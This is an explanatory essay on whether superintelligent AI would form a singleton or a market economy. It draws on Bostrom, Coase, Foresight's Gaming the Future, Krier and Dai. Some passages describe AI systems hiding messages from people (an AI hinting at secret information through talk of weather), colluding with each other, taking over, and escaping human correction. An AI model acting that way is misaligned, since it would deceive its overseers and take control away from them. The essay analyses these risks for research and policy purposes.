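# Singleton or market order among superintelligent systems

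## The question and the concepts it needs

Superintelligent AI systems, meaning systems that outperform the best humans at nearly all mental work, may come to run the economy: its mines, factories, power stations and laboratories. Full automation would not end scarcity, because energy that runs a data center cannot also smelt aluminum. Computing power, energy and matter would still have to be divided among competing uses. A single system could decide how to divide them according to one set of goals, or many owners with their own goals could trade at prices. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for both outcomes, sometimes as forecasts and sometimes as aims.

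Companies already allocate computing power in both ways. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described years of scarcity inside the company, with each team's productivity tied to its share of the machines. He said that the "most intense internal conversations" at OpenAI concern how to divide them. Companies also rent Nvidia's processors from one another at market prices. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, reported that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on those rental prices, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later date. The launch was delayed because, as Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, CME would not have regulatory approval in time. The rental market does not depend on the futures, though. The same processor can go through both systems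 in a week, if a company rents it at a market price and a manager then assigns it to a team.

### What a singleton is

The one-system outcome is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that covers much more than a central planner. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

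Bostrom's examples of what could be a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nothing else could thwart its plans. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and the "agency" consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code spreads until it is universal. Its followers are required to treat each other better than outsiders, so once enough agents follow it and can monitor each other well enough, joining benefits even those who do not care about the code. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is also detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior across the whole world.

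He also insists that a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could choose its goals. A superintelligent machine in this role might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. *Singleton*, the LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, similarly says that a singleton can allow diverse forms of organization so long as they stay within strict bounds.

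Pablo proposed a somewhat different test on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that humanity would be a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent. A world republic that reverses its policies at every election might have both of the powers Bostrom requires and still fail Pablo's test, because it might not behave much like a single agent. Bostrom's test is easier to apply, since one can ask of any proposed world order who could successfully defy it.

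The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book, defines this as a world where no single agent takes over. The guide adds that multipolar worlds are harder to predict, because a forecaster needs to know how the agents interact as well as what each one wants.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called it an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

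His first reason is historical. Social organization has moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational bodies and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in a single order. This is suggestive at best, since the last step has not gone smoothly. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, but none of them has given it the power to tax or redraw borders.

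Technology could make a singleton more or less likely. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI would help a singleton form or hold on to power, while cryptography could make strongly centralized kinds harder to build. Bostrom gives particular weight to a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building materials and machines atom by atom), because an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Political support for a singleton could also grow if some global problems, such as arms races, prove unsolvable without one. This could happen especially after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Bostrom also says that enlightened resistance might prevent a singleton if the costs and risks of creating one outweigh the benefits.

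The last consideration is stability. With good enough security technology, a singleton might last forever. Bostrom does not work out the arithmetic, but it probably supports the hypothesis more strongly than the historical trend does. Suppose a multipolar world has a 1 percent chance in each century of turning into a singleton, and a singleton never turns back. The chance that the world is still multipolar after *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 1 percent after about 460 centuries. The argument fails if the risk shrinks quickly enough, for instance because civilization spreads across space faster than any one power can follow. It also doesn't predict when a singleton would form or what kind it would be. Either a world republic with busy markets or a machine that plans every factory would confirm the hypothesis.

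### Two separate questions

That last possibility shows why it helps to separate two questions that the literature often conflates. The first is whether there is a final authority that can overrule everyone else. The second is whether resources below that level are allocated by direction or by exchange. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Resources move by direction | Resources move by trade |
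|---|---|---|
| **One final authority** | A superintelligent machine assigns every processor and power plant itself | A superintelligent machine keeps the peace and enforces contracts while its inhabitants trade |
| **Several top-level powers** | Rival AI systems each plan the economy of their own territory | AI systems with separate owners trade across borders, with no common government above them |

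Real cases are usually mixtures. Today's world has many sovereign states, most of them with market economies, and those markets contain large companies whose managers direct work by giving orders. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a future that is also hard to classify, in which humans and AIs have settled a large part of reachable space. Markets allocate resources, and democratic governments form a hierarchy of federations whose rules get weaker as their territory gets wider. If the widest federation could put down any challenger, this would be a singleton with trade below it. If it can only ask its members to follow some ground rules, the world is multipolar.

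Keeping the questions apart makes it easier to see what a given argument can establish. The danger of arms races is a reason to want a final authority, but not to have it set the price of electricity. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. This is an objection to central direction, and it doesn't apply to a world government with free markets. The number of top-level powers can also matter in its own right. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that rivalry between superintelligences would limit how much each could take from humans, because humans could flee to a competitor. Under a monopolist, humans would have to rely on its interest in keeping them productive, which Thompson thinks is worse for them, though still better than extermination.

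### Prices, principals and preferences

A few terms from economics recur throughout the debate, and one example illustrates most of them. Suppose an AI that schedules ships has 100 spare hours of computing time, worth $2 an hour in its own work. A second AI, which designs drugs, could do work worth $5 an hour with that time. They agree on a price of $3 an hour, so the shipping AI gains $1 an hour and the drug AI gains $2.

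A price, here $3 an hour, is the rate at which owners exchange one thing for another. It also gives anyone else whose project would earn less than $3 an hour a reason to leave the computing time to others, even if they know nothing about ships or drugs. Goldstein and Salib describe how people can learn about scarcity, preferences and opportunity costs (what one gives up by not using a resource elsewhere) from prices without understanding the whole situation.

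The trade is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off by its own standards and none worse off. When no such change remains, economists call the allocation Pareto efficient. A standard theorem holds that competitive markets reach this point under certain conditions. Monopoly, costs that fall on outsiders, and deals too expensive to arrange can each prevent this. A Pareto efficient allocation may also be unfair. A world in which one AI owns everything and wants to keep it is Pareto efficient, because any gift to someone else would leave the owner worse off.

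The principal is the person, group or system on whose behalf an agent acts. In the example, the principals might be a shipping company and a hospital group, and they may end up richer rather than the AIs. Counting AIs therefore does not answer the question. A thousand copies of one model have plenty of reasons to trade if each works for a different principal. If different models all serve one principal, they are closer to the departments of one company, even when they bid against each other. *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes a system of this second kind, in which AI agents bid for work instead of receiving roles from an engineer. Performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market design, such as the auction. This is some evidence that auctions can be useful inside a designed system, but the system is not yet a market order,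 which requires separate owners with goals of their own.

A utility function represents an agent's goals by giving each outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent facing uncertainty picks the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability. If an AI scores three outcomes at 10, 4 and 0, it prefers an even gamble between the best and the worst, which averages 5, to the middle outcome for certain. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. So two AIs that wanted to merge into one system that pursues a combination of their goals could not just add up their scores. They would first have to agree how much weight each side gets.

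### Why firms exist

Much of a market economy runs without prices. An employee who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because wages changed. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why these islands of planning exist if prices work so well, and answered that using a market has costs. Buyers must find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Over longer periods, they often cannot know exactly what they will need, so a contract that spells everything out is impractical. A firm replaces many of these separate contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits.

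The harder question was why one big firm does not carry out all production, if organizing saves these costs. Coase's main answer was that managing gets harder with size. Each additional transaction tends to cost more to organize than the one before, and an overstretched manager makes more mistakes about where people and machines are most useful. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend to organize it. If *c*(*n*) is the cost of organizing the *n*th transaction inside and *m* is the cost of using the market, the firm expands while *c*(*n*) is below *m* and stops when they are equal. For example, if the market costs $10 per transaction, and the internal cost starts at $4 and rises by one cent each time, the firm stops at about 600 transactions.

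New technology can change both *c*(*n*) and *m*. Coase noted that the telephone would make firms larger if it reduced the cost of managing at a distance more than the cost of using markets, and smaller if it did the reverse. AI could also have either effect. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI collectives could plan more centrally than human organizations, which need deep hierarchies because people communicate slowly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) predicts that scarcity and dispersed knowledge will favor many cheap, specialized agents in something like a market. In Coase's terms, the two papers disagree about the relative size of the two costs, which his theory cannot settle without measurements. In the extreme case where *c*(*n*) stays below *m* however large *n* becomes, a single firm would organize all production.

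Even that firm would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense unless it could also defeat any challenger. Coase made a related distinction between firms, which arise voluntarily because they are more efficient, and planning imposed by the state. A manager who organizes work badly loses it to the open market, but a singleton that planned badly might face no such check. Its existence would therefore be no evidence that central direction was more efficient.

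There are several competing views of the future of this boundary. Some writers see civilization as a decentralized superintelligence that AI will extend, while others expect AIs to merge and stop needing markets. Bostrom thinks a singleton might restrain ruinous competition. The economist Robin Hanson has described a competitive economy of emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, and Goldstein and Salib defend markets under democratic government. These writers disagree about whether there will still be many separate goals and owners, whether AIs with different goals could merge, and whether a unified system would still need prices. They also disagree about whether AI favors larger organizations or more trade, whether rivals would quickly use up the unclaimed resources of space, and how humans would fare under each arrangement.

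## The case that civilization is already a decentralized superintelligence

The computer scientist Mark Miller helped write a reply to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), he described his reaction to the book, which he admitted to exaggerating for clarity. He thought Bostrom was predicting a permanent dictator and then proposing that philosophers work out how to make the dictator benevolent. Miller agreed with Bostrom that the world will contain superintelligences with minds very different from ours, and that they could do great harm. But he thought people already had long experience with superintelligences of this kind, in the form of states, companies and other large institutions.

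Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann replied in *Gaming the Future*, which they wrote for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies. They argue that civilization is a superintelligence already aligned with human interests, so people should admit new AIs to it instead of building a singleton to replace it. In a simplified version for the forum LessWrong, also titled *Gaming the Future*, Duettmann (2024) credits the key ideas to Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler.

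### How a society can be smarter than its members

Calling civilization a superintelligence requires a way to measure the intelligence of something that is not a single mind. In *Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) uses a thought experiment from papers that Miller and Drexler published in 1988. An examiner passes problems through a window into a box and offers rewards for solving them. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else, whatever the reward. A box containing a person solves many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilization solves vastly more still. If intelligence is the range of problems that the contents of the box can solve, civilization is more intelligent than any of its members.

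Civilization manages this although each member knows very little. Nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, but thousands of people, most of whom never meet, make pencils together. A post office clerk doesn't need to know that a parcel is a birthday present, and the sender doesn't need to know the truck schedules. Duettmann compares the post office counter to a software interface, which lets one program use another without access to its inner workings. She thinks dispersed knowledge, Hayek's theme, is a bigger obstacle than conflicting interests, because even people who only wanted to help each other would mostly not know how.

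### Why exchange should be voluntary

Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, the original version of the chapter, explains the second step with a chart of how much two people, Alice and Bob, like each possible outcome. Suppose a change would raise Alice's score by 10 and lower Bob's by 4. A planner adding up their scores would approve, because the total rises by 6. But Bob would resist. Expecting this, Alice may try to weaken him first, and Bob, expecting that, may attack before she does. *Skim the Manual* calls this a Hobbesian trap. If Alice instead pays Bob 5, she still gains 5 and he gains 1, so both have a reason to agree.

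This is the Pareto improvement described in the previous section. The authors rely on it because they doubt that anyone could meaningfully compare the gains and losses of minds as different as humans and future AIs. A voluntary deal requires no such comparison, because each side only has to judge whether the deal is better for itself. Most deals also involve a few parties and leave almost everyone else unaffected, so billions of them can go ahead at once. Miller calls the result "paretotropism", meaning that civilization grows toward Pareto improvements as a plant grows toward light, without having any goal of its own.

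The evidence offered for this is a historical decline in poverty and violence. About nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day in 1820, compared with about one in ten in 2015. Violence reportedly caused from under 5 percent to about 60 percent of deaths in various prehistoric and stateless societies, while international violence reportedly caused 0.04 percent of deaths worldwide in 2007. The violence figures aren't directly comparable, because the modern one leaves out murders and civil wars and comes from a single year without a major war. The fall in poverty is much better evidence that life has improved, but it coincided with scientific discovery, public health campaigns and stronger states as well as growing trade, so it doesn't show how much voluntary exchange contributed.

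### Admitting AIs to the existing order

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, applies this reasoning to machines. Whoever builds an aligned singleton has to decide what it should want, and people have disagreed about values for as long as there has been philosophy. A framework of property and contract doesn't require them to agree on values. A monastery and a casino can buy electricity from the same company and use the same courts. *Welcome New Players* therefore recommends a system that "never has to come to an agreement about any one thing". This is a little too strong, because members still have to agree on who owns what and which actions count as force. But agreeing on rules is probably easier than agreeing on the purpose of the whole world.

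An AI would also have a reason to keep the rules, as long as it was a small player among many. It could gain far more from the others' work than it could seize by force, and the others could combine against it if it tried to use force.

A separate argument is that believing a singleton is coming would be dangerous even if one were impossible to build. If a country with nuclear weapons came to believe that a rival's AI would soon be able to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack while it still could.

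A calculation that is not in the book shows when this would happen. Say a country values its present position at 100, a takeover at 0, and a war that prevents the takeover at 40. If the chance of a takeover is *p*, waiting is worth 100(1 − *p*) on average, so the country attacks once it believes *p* is above 60 percent. If a nuclear war would leave it with only 5, *p* has to exceed 95 percent, which helps explain how deterrence can hold even between bitter rivals. The country also has no reason to attack if it expects decent treatment. If life under the singleton is worth 50 to it, waiting is always worth at least 50, which is better than a war that leaves it with 40.

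The first-strike argument is therefore a good reason not to race openly for sole control, but it has less force against a singleton that credibly shares its benefits or that nobody sees coming. The incentive to strike first also threatens a multipolar world in which each power fears that another will pull ahead. The authors propose making a takeover implausible, through rival powers that monitor each other and computers that no attacker can break into, however intelligent. Miller cites seL4, an operating system core whose designers proved mathematically that it does what they specified. He concedes that the software the world runs on is insecure and that attackers currently have the advantage.

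### Divided powers

The authors look to the US Constitution for how to design such an order. Its framers also had to create something more powerful than any citizen, and they couldn't rely on its good intentions. They gave officials only the powers their jobs required and set the branches of government against each other. This made government slower, which the authors consider an acceptable tradeoff. The framers mainly wanted to prevent tyranny, not to create a government that served everyone perfectly. The authors likewise think AI could lead to so many terrible outcomes that simply avoiding them would be a great success.

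This makes sense if the worst outcomes are permanent, because a society that has only missed the best one can keep improving. But checks and balances depend on who does the checking. The authors praise the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as a system that corrected itself when one member grew too strong. Under it, outside powers guaranteed the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, but one of those guarantors, France, seized Strasbourg from the Empire in 1681.

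AIs might also conspire with each other. The book describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, who gave an AI damaging inside information about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the information, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When asked for investment advice, the AI wrote about clouds on the horizon. A human reader would have missed the hint, but a second AI understood it and changed its own investment advice. AIs that can pass hidden messages like this are a poor check on each other if they share an interest in deceiving people.

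### Krier's bargaining agents

*Gaming the Future* also predicts that AI assistants will make it cheaper to find partners, negotiate and enforce deals. Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, builds a political program on the same idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from another of Coase's arguments, that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbors could settle their conflict by a private deal, without regulation. In practice they rarely do, because bargaining among so many people costs too much. Krier thinks personal AI agents could remove most of that cost.

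In one of Krier's examples, a diesel delivery truck's planned route runs down a street where a child with asthma lives. Each household's agent tells the truck's agent what payment it would accept for the fumes. Krier gives no figures, but suppose that 19 households would accept 5 cents each and the child's family wants $3, for a total of $3.95. If a detour would cost the truck $2.50, it takes the detour. If the detour would cost $6, the truck pays the "clean air fee" and drives through, and every household gets a payment it considers worth the fumes. A ban on diesel trucks would have forced the detour in both cases. The agents can also drop the price to zero for a neighbor in labor on the way to the hospital.

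The example assumes that residents have a right to clean air. If trucks instead have a right to drive through, the residents must offer at least $2.50 to make the truck go around. They can if the family can spare its $3. If the family can afford only $1, the street's total offer is $1.95 and the truck drives through. The harm to the child is the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on who starts with the right and how much the family can pay. Krier accepts this. He calls the starting rights a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics, and he suggests publicly funded agents or computing credits for people who could not otherwise take part.

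People can also lie about their price. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can hold out for a much higher price. Krier proposes that the owners form a club in which each privately states a minimum and all receive the same price, so that most gain nothing by exaggerating. But everyone will accept the price only if it meets the highest minimum, so the owner who states that minimum can still gain by exaggerating. Krier also proposes taxing people on the values they claim. Cheaper computing would not solve the problem of exaggerated prices, because it comes from the owners' incentives.

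Krier doesn't expect bargaining to replace government, either. Courts would have to make the trucking company pay its fee. He wants the state to ban actions like releasing a pathogen outright, because somebody who wants to do that isn't trying to bargain. So he is proposing a market in which the state has final authority, at least within each country.

### General intelligence as a patchwork

Krier also co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do. The paper's "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of specialized agents, none of which has general ability alone. Most safety research assumes instead that it will arrive as a single system. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent divides up the job. A second finds news and company filings, a third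 extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

One report is a long way from general intelligence. One proposal is that a patchwork AGI would exist once a network routinely solved problems beyond any of its members, across a wide enough range of fields. There might be no clear moment when this happens, or it could happen suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for assigning tasks.

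One premise of the hypothesis, that single agents have gaps in ability, has weakened since the paper appeared in December 2025. According to the paper, most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and as single agents become more capable, fewer jobs need a group. The economic premise, that specialists are cheaper for routine work, does not depend on these gaps.

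A patchwork doesn't have to be a market either, since all four agents in the example could work for one company. The paper also describes agents that buy skills from each other, and it leaves open which arrangement will arise where.

DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* places less trust in spontaneous order than Miller does. It warns that agents could collude or fail to coordinate in ways that tests of each agent alone would not reveal. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise describes a gap between checking individual agents and making the whole system safe. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore proposes purpose-built markets, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, with humans approving what comes out. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies agent economies by whether anyone designed them and how open they are to the outside. It treats an undesigned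 and fully open economy as equivalent to AIs joining the human one, which is close to what *Gaming the Future* recommends.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and call the idea of a single godlike mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting people, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the wider economy. They also cite their own experiments on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models' reasoning contained debates between different perspectives. By amplifying these debates, the researchers found that they accounted for part of the models' accuracy on hard problems. Training that rewarded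 only correct answers made such debates more common.

These experiments are good evidence that argument improves reasoning, but they give little reason to reject a singleton. The voices in the debate belong to one model, own nothing and work for the same user, so a singleton could hold the same debates internally. The paper's political argument is more relevant. It holds, as Miller does, that power should check power. For instance, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might review the one that a government ministry uses.

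### Superintelligence without a single goal

All these writers stretch the word "superintelligence" beyond its usual meaning. In *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, the economist Glen Weyl explicitly extends it to religions, corporations, markets and democracies. These institutions pass the box test because they solve problems that no individual could. *On visions of a good future for humanity* sets a higher standard, requiring a superintelligence to be more capable than whole companies and societies as well as individual people. Civilization cannot meet this standard, since it cannot outperform itself. Bostrom's book includes a category for collective superintelligence, but a group of minds qualifies only if it far outperforms anything that exists today. Miller's thesis can therefore be true in his sense of the word without settling whether a machine could overtake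 civilization.

The box test also relies on an examiner who chooses the problems and pays for solutions, but nobody outside civilization does this. Civilization mostly solves problems that somebody inside it can pay for or win political support for, so a disease of the very poor may go untreated even if chemists could find a drug. *Welcome New Players* accepts that civilization has no utility function and holds that its intelligence and safety both depend on this. But then calling civilization "aligned" can only mean that the process tends to produce results that are good for people, rather than that it pursues the right goals, as the word would mean for a single agent.

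A society without a common goal can also know what to do and still fail to do it. Foresight Institute's *Overview* of the book says that perhaps the biggest problems arise when everyone would prefer a different state of the world but cannot coordinate to reach it. One example is an arms race, which a single agent in control of both sides would stop.

### Whose interests civilization serves

Showing that civilization serves human interests is harder than showing that it is intelligent. Voluntary exchange helps people who own something and can enforce their rights. When an Atlantic slave trader sold a woman to a planter, both men gained by their own standards, and she had no say because the law treated her as property. Settlers who took land by conquest could later trade it voluntarily among themselves.

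Even ending such injustices can fail the Pareto standard, because the standard takes the current distribution of rights as its starting point. Freeing a slave makes the owner worse off, so it counts as a Pareto improvement only if somebody compensates the owner. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted the owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

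One reply is that slavery was never voluntary. *Iterate the Game*, the last chapter of the updated book, describes a person's control over their own body as a boundary that has become non-negotiable, and every other right, including property, as a convention that people have worked out between them. This rules out slavery, but through a prior rule about bodies rather than through exchange. That rule protects conquered peoples much less, because their land rights depended on conventions that the conquerors did not share.

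Miller gave a better answer in his talk to the Foresight Institute. He said that until a few hundred years ago, large institutions were mostly tools of terrible oppression. He attributes the change to people learning to divide power and make the parts work together under rules. His examples include democracy, the rule of law, individual rights and double-entry bookkeeping. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that civilization as such is aligned. But the US Constitution divided power in 1787 and protected slavery for more than 70 years, until a civil war ended it. Enslaved people held none of the divided power, so the branches of government could check each other without protecting them.

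Dividing power, then, mainly protects those who have some of it. The book attributes human cruelty to animals to the lack of any framework of consent between species, but its theory barely covers very unequal parties. At *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, a seminar that Miller gave with Robin Hanson, someone asked how unequal bargaining power would change the Alice and Bob charts. The only reply in the notes is that it would be interesting to see them.

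Humans could be the weaker party in an economy full of superintelligent AIs. The authors hope that people will strengthen themselves with AI and other technologies, and that even far superior AIs would gain from trading with them. Their case also assumes that no entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, because it may then no longer need to respect the rules. A large group of AIs acting together would pose the same danger, even if each one was small.

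## The case that merged AIs would have no use for markets

Miller and Krier expect AIs to join the market economy and make it work better. Other writers think people trade mainly because their minds are separate. People cannot copy each other's skills, see what others want or prove that they will keep a promise. AIs might be able to do all three, which could leave them little reason to trade.

AIs could come to have no use for markets through merger or through copying, which the literature often fails to distinguish. In a merger, AIs with different goals agree to combine into one system that pursues a mixture of those goals. With copying, the owner of a single AI runs so many copies of it that they do most of the economy's work. Copying requires no bargain between rivals, because there is only one set of goals from the start.

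### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai started with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, the losses that occur when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

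Dai thought merging would be much more attractive for two AIs. They would build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions and give it all their information and property. The new AI would have no private interests, so it would create no continuing agency costs. The original AIs would only have to verify, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goals. If they traded instead, they would incur transaction costs forever.

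A merger could prevent failed trades between the shipping AI and the drug AI from the first section, which value an hour of computing time at $2 and $5 respectively. Suppose the shipping AI wrongly guesses that the drug AI would pay $7, and holds out for $6. The deal fails, and the shipping AI keeps 100 hours that would have been worth $300 more to the drug AI. A merged AI would know both values and could move the hours without negotiating a price.

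A calculation that is not in Dai's post shows when merging is cheaper than trading. Let *c* be the yearly cost of trading, *a* the yearly agency cost after a merger, *V* the one-time cost of verification and *r* the interest rate. A yearly cost that continues forever is equivalent to a single payment today of that cost divided by *r*, so merging is cheaper if *V* + *a*/*r* is less than *c*/*r*. Suppose trading costs $10 million a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, so that trading is equivalent to paying $200 million today. Two companies with agency costs of $12 million a year should keep trading, even if verification is free. Two AIs with no agency costs should merge if verification costs less than $200 million. At an interest rate of 1 percent, that limit rises to $1 billion, so patient AIs have more reason to merge.

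But AI could also make trading cheaper, as Krier expects. If *c* falls to $1 million a year, merging pays at 5 percent interest only if verification costs less than $20 million. Dai's argument therefore works only if verification becomes cheap while trade stays fairly expensive. He had reason to expect this, because checking a new AI during construction seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Rivals might still be unable to agree on a joint AI or verify it, and a mistake would be serious because they would have given it everything they own.

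Dai concluded that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton. Unlike the takeovers that Miller fears, each merger would have the consent of the AIs involved and be a Pareto improvement for them, but it might leave others worse off. Humans could not join, so they would remain separate owners who could trade with the merged AI but no longer choose between rival AIs.

Some minds might be unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals. Dai thought a group of them could adopt one combined utility function, with a trusted third party to check that each member did so. This process might stop before it produced a singleton, because once only two groups are left, there is no third party to check that both keep the agreement.

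In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai pointed out a problem for human control. Some safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let a human shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, because the human would also gain power over the other AI's goals. If merging is an important competitive advantage, AIs that accept human control would lose out to those that don't.

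### Copies that serve one principal

Dai described the copying mechanism in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). It requires only many copies of an AI that is trying to do what one person wants. The AIs don't need to have explicit utility functions or be able to combine them.

He started from the advantages that big companies already have. They can spread fixed costs over more sales, and some products become more useful as more people use them. Mergers between monopolies in different industries can also reduce waste, because the merged company can supply its own divisions at cost.

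For example, suppose one monopolist makes engines for $20 each and another puts them into boats at no further cost. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 100 − *P* boats. If each company sets the price that maximizes its own profit, the engine maker charges $60 per engine and the boat builder charges $80 per boat. They sell 20 boats and make a combined profit of $1,200. A merged company would charge $60 a boat and sell 40, for a profit of $1,600. The owners and the customers both gain, because the boat builder no longer adds its markup to an engine price that already includes one.

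Companies still stop growing at some point because, according to Dai, the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. A company of 10 people has 45 pairs who might have to deal with each other, and a company of 1,000 has 499,500. Employees hide mistakes, compete for promotion and tell their managers what they want to hear, so companies spend money monitoring them. Dai argued that nearly all of these costs would disappear if every worker were an AI that wanted only what the chief executive wanted.

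In Coase's terms, the cost of organizing one more transaction inside the company would rise more slowly. In the first section's example, where the cost rose by one cent with each transaction, the company stopped at 600 transactions. If the cost rose by a tenth of a cent instead, the company would stop at 6,000.

On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AI should not control everything. He thought it quite plausible that some countries would foresee this, nationalize all their productive resources and put them under one AI, which might serve a supreme leader or a small, close-knit group. Such a country could outcompete any country that refused to do the same and had no other advantage to make up for it.

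This would not produce a singleton at first. Several countries could each have a planned economy and still trade or fight with one another, as in the lower left corner of the table in the first section. The efficiency argument is also incomplete, because it covers only the costs that arise when people want different things. Coase's overstretched managers also make honest mistakes, and perfectly loyal workers can too.

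Copies don't automatically share a principal's aims, either. *AGIs as collectives*, an essay about large groups of cooperating AIs, warns that the members of such a group may have different goals even if they started out identical. Two copies of an AI that each want their own project to succeed could compete for the same processors. So Dai's argument depends on first solving a large part of the alignment problem, enough to make every copy loyal to the same person.

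A similar idea has since appeared in economics. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) distinguishes how good AI agents are at individual skills from how well they work together. In a post introducing the essay, Imas said that past a certain threshold, AI could break the "Coasian ceiling on firm size". He added that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, so AIs could be approaching this threshold without the usual tests showing it.

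### A company run by one mind

Loyal workers would still have to know what to do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel addresses this problem in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He is 25 percent sure that it roughly describes how such companies will work.

Patel imagines a Google whose workers and managers are all AIs. The company could run a million copies of its best engineer, each with the same skills and judgment. It could also copy whole teams that have worked well together. An AI version of the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. The human Pichai has to rely on filtered reports because he cannot watch 200,000 employees, but an AI Pichai's attention would be limited only by the number of processors it ran on.

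Patel also expects the central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar," to keep creating specialized copies and reabsorbing what they learn. This could happen through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Patel calls this merging too, but it combines the knowledge of AIs that already share the same goals, whereas Dai's 2008 merger combines different goals.

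A company like this would have little reason to pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needed. Patel therefore expects companies to become much larger, but he doesn't think one will inevitably take over the whole economy. Internal planning can be more efficient than competition in the short run, but a company also needs an outside measure of whether its plans are any good, and profits and losses provide one. Patel expects markets to keep selecting the institutions best at producing valuable goods.

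He also sees a new agency problem between a company's shareholders and the AIs that run it, because the AIs would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do today. Copying may therefore eliminate conflicts among the workers but make it harder for the owners to check on them. Dai's planned economy would have the same weakness, since its leader would be one human supervising a system that knows far more.

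### What markets are for

*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further than Patel. It responds to a tweet in which Krier wrote that most innovations come from cooperation and competition, not from a single genius. The essay attributes this to human limitations. People collaborate because no one can hold all knowledge or live long enough to master everything. An AI that learned protein folding could pass on the skill by sharing its weights, much like copying a file.

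The essay then lists four institutions and the limit each one exists to overcome. Its answer to all four limits is that a unified intelligence could observe all its parts, coordinate them perfectly and share resources optimally. The last column of the table applies that answer to each institution.

| Institution | Limit it answers | Claim about a unified AI |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | People cannot directly verify and compare each other's utility functions | It can see what all its parts need |
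| Prices | Information about preferences and production is scattered and hidden | It can observe this information directly |
| Contracts | People cannot directly verify commitments, so they have to create trust | Its parts already act together and need no promises |
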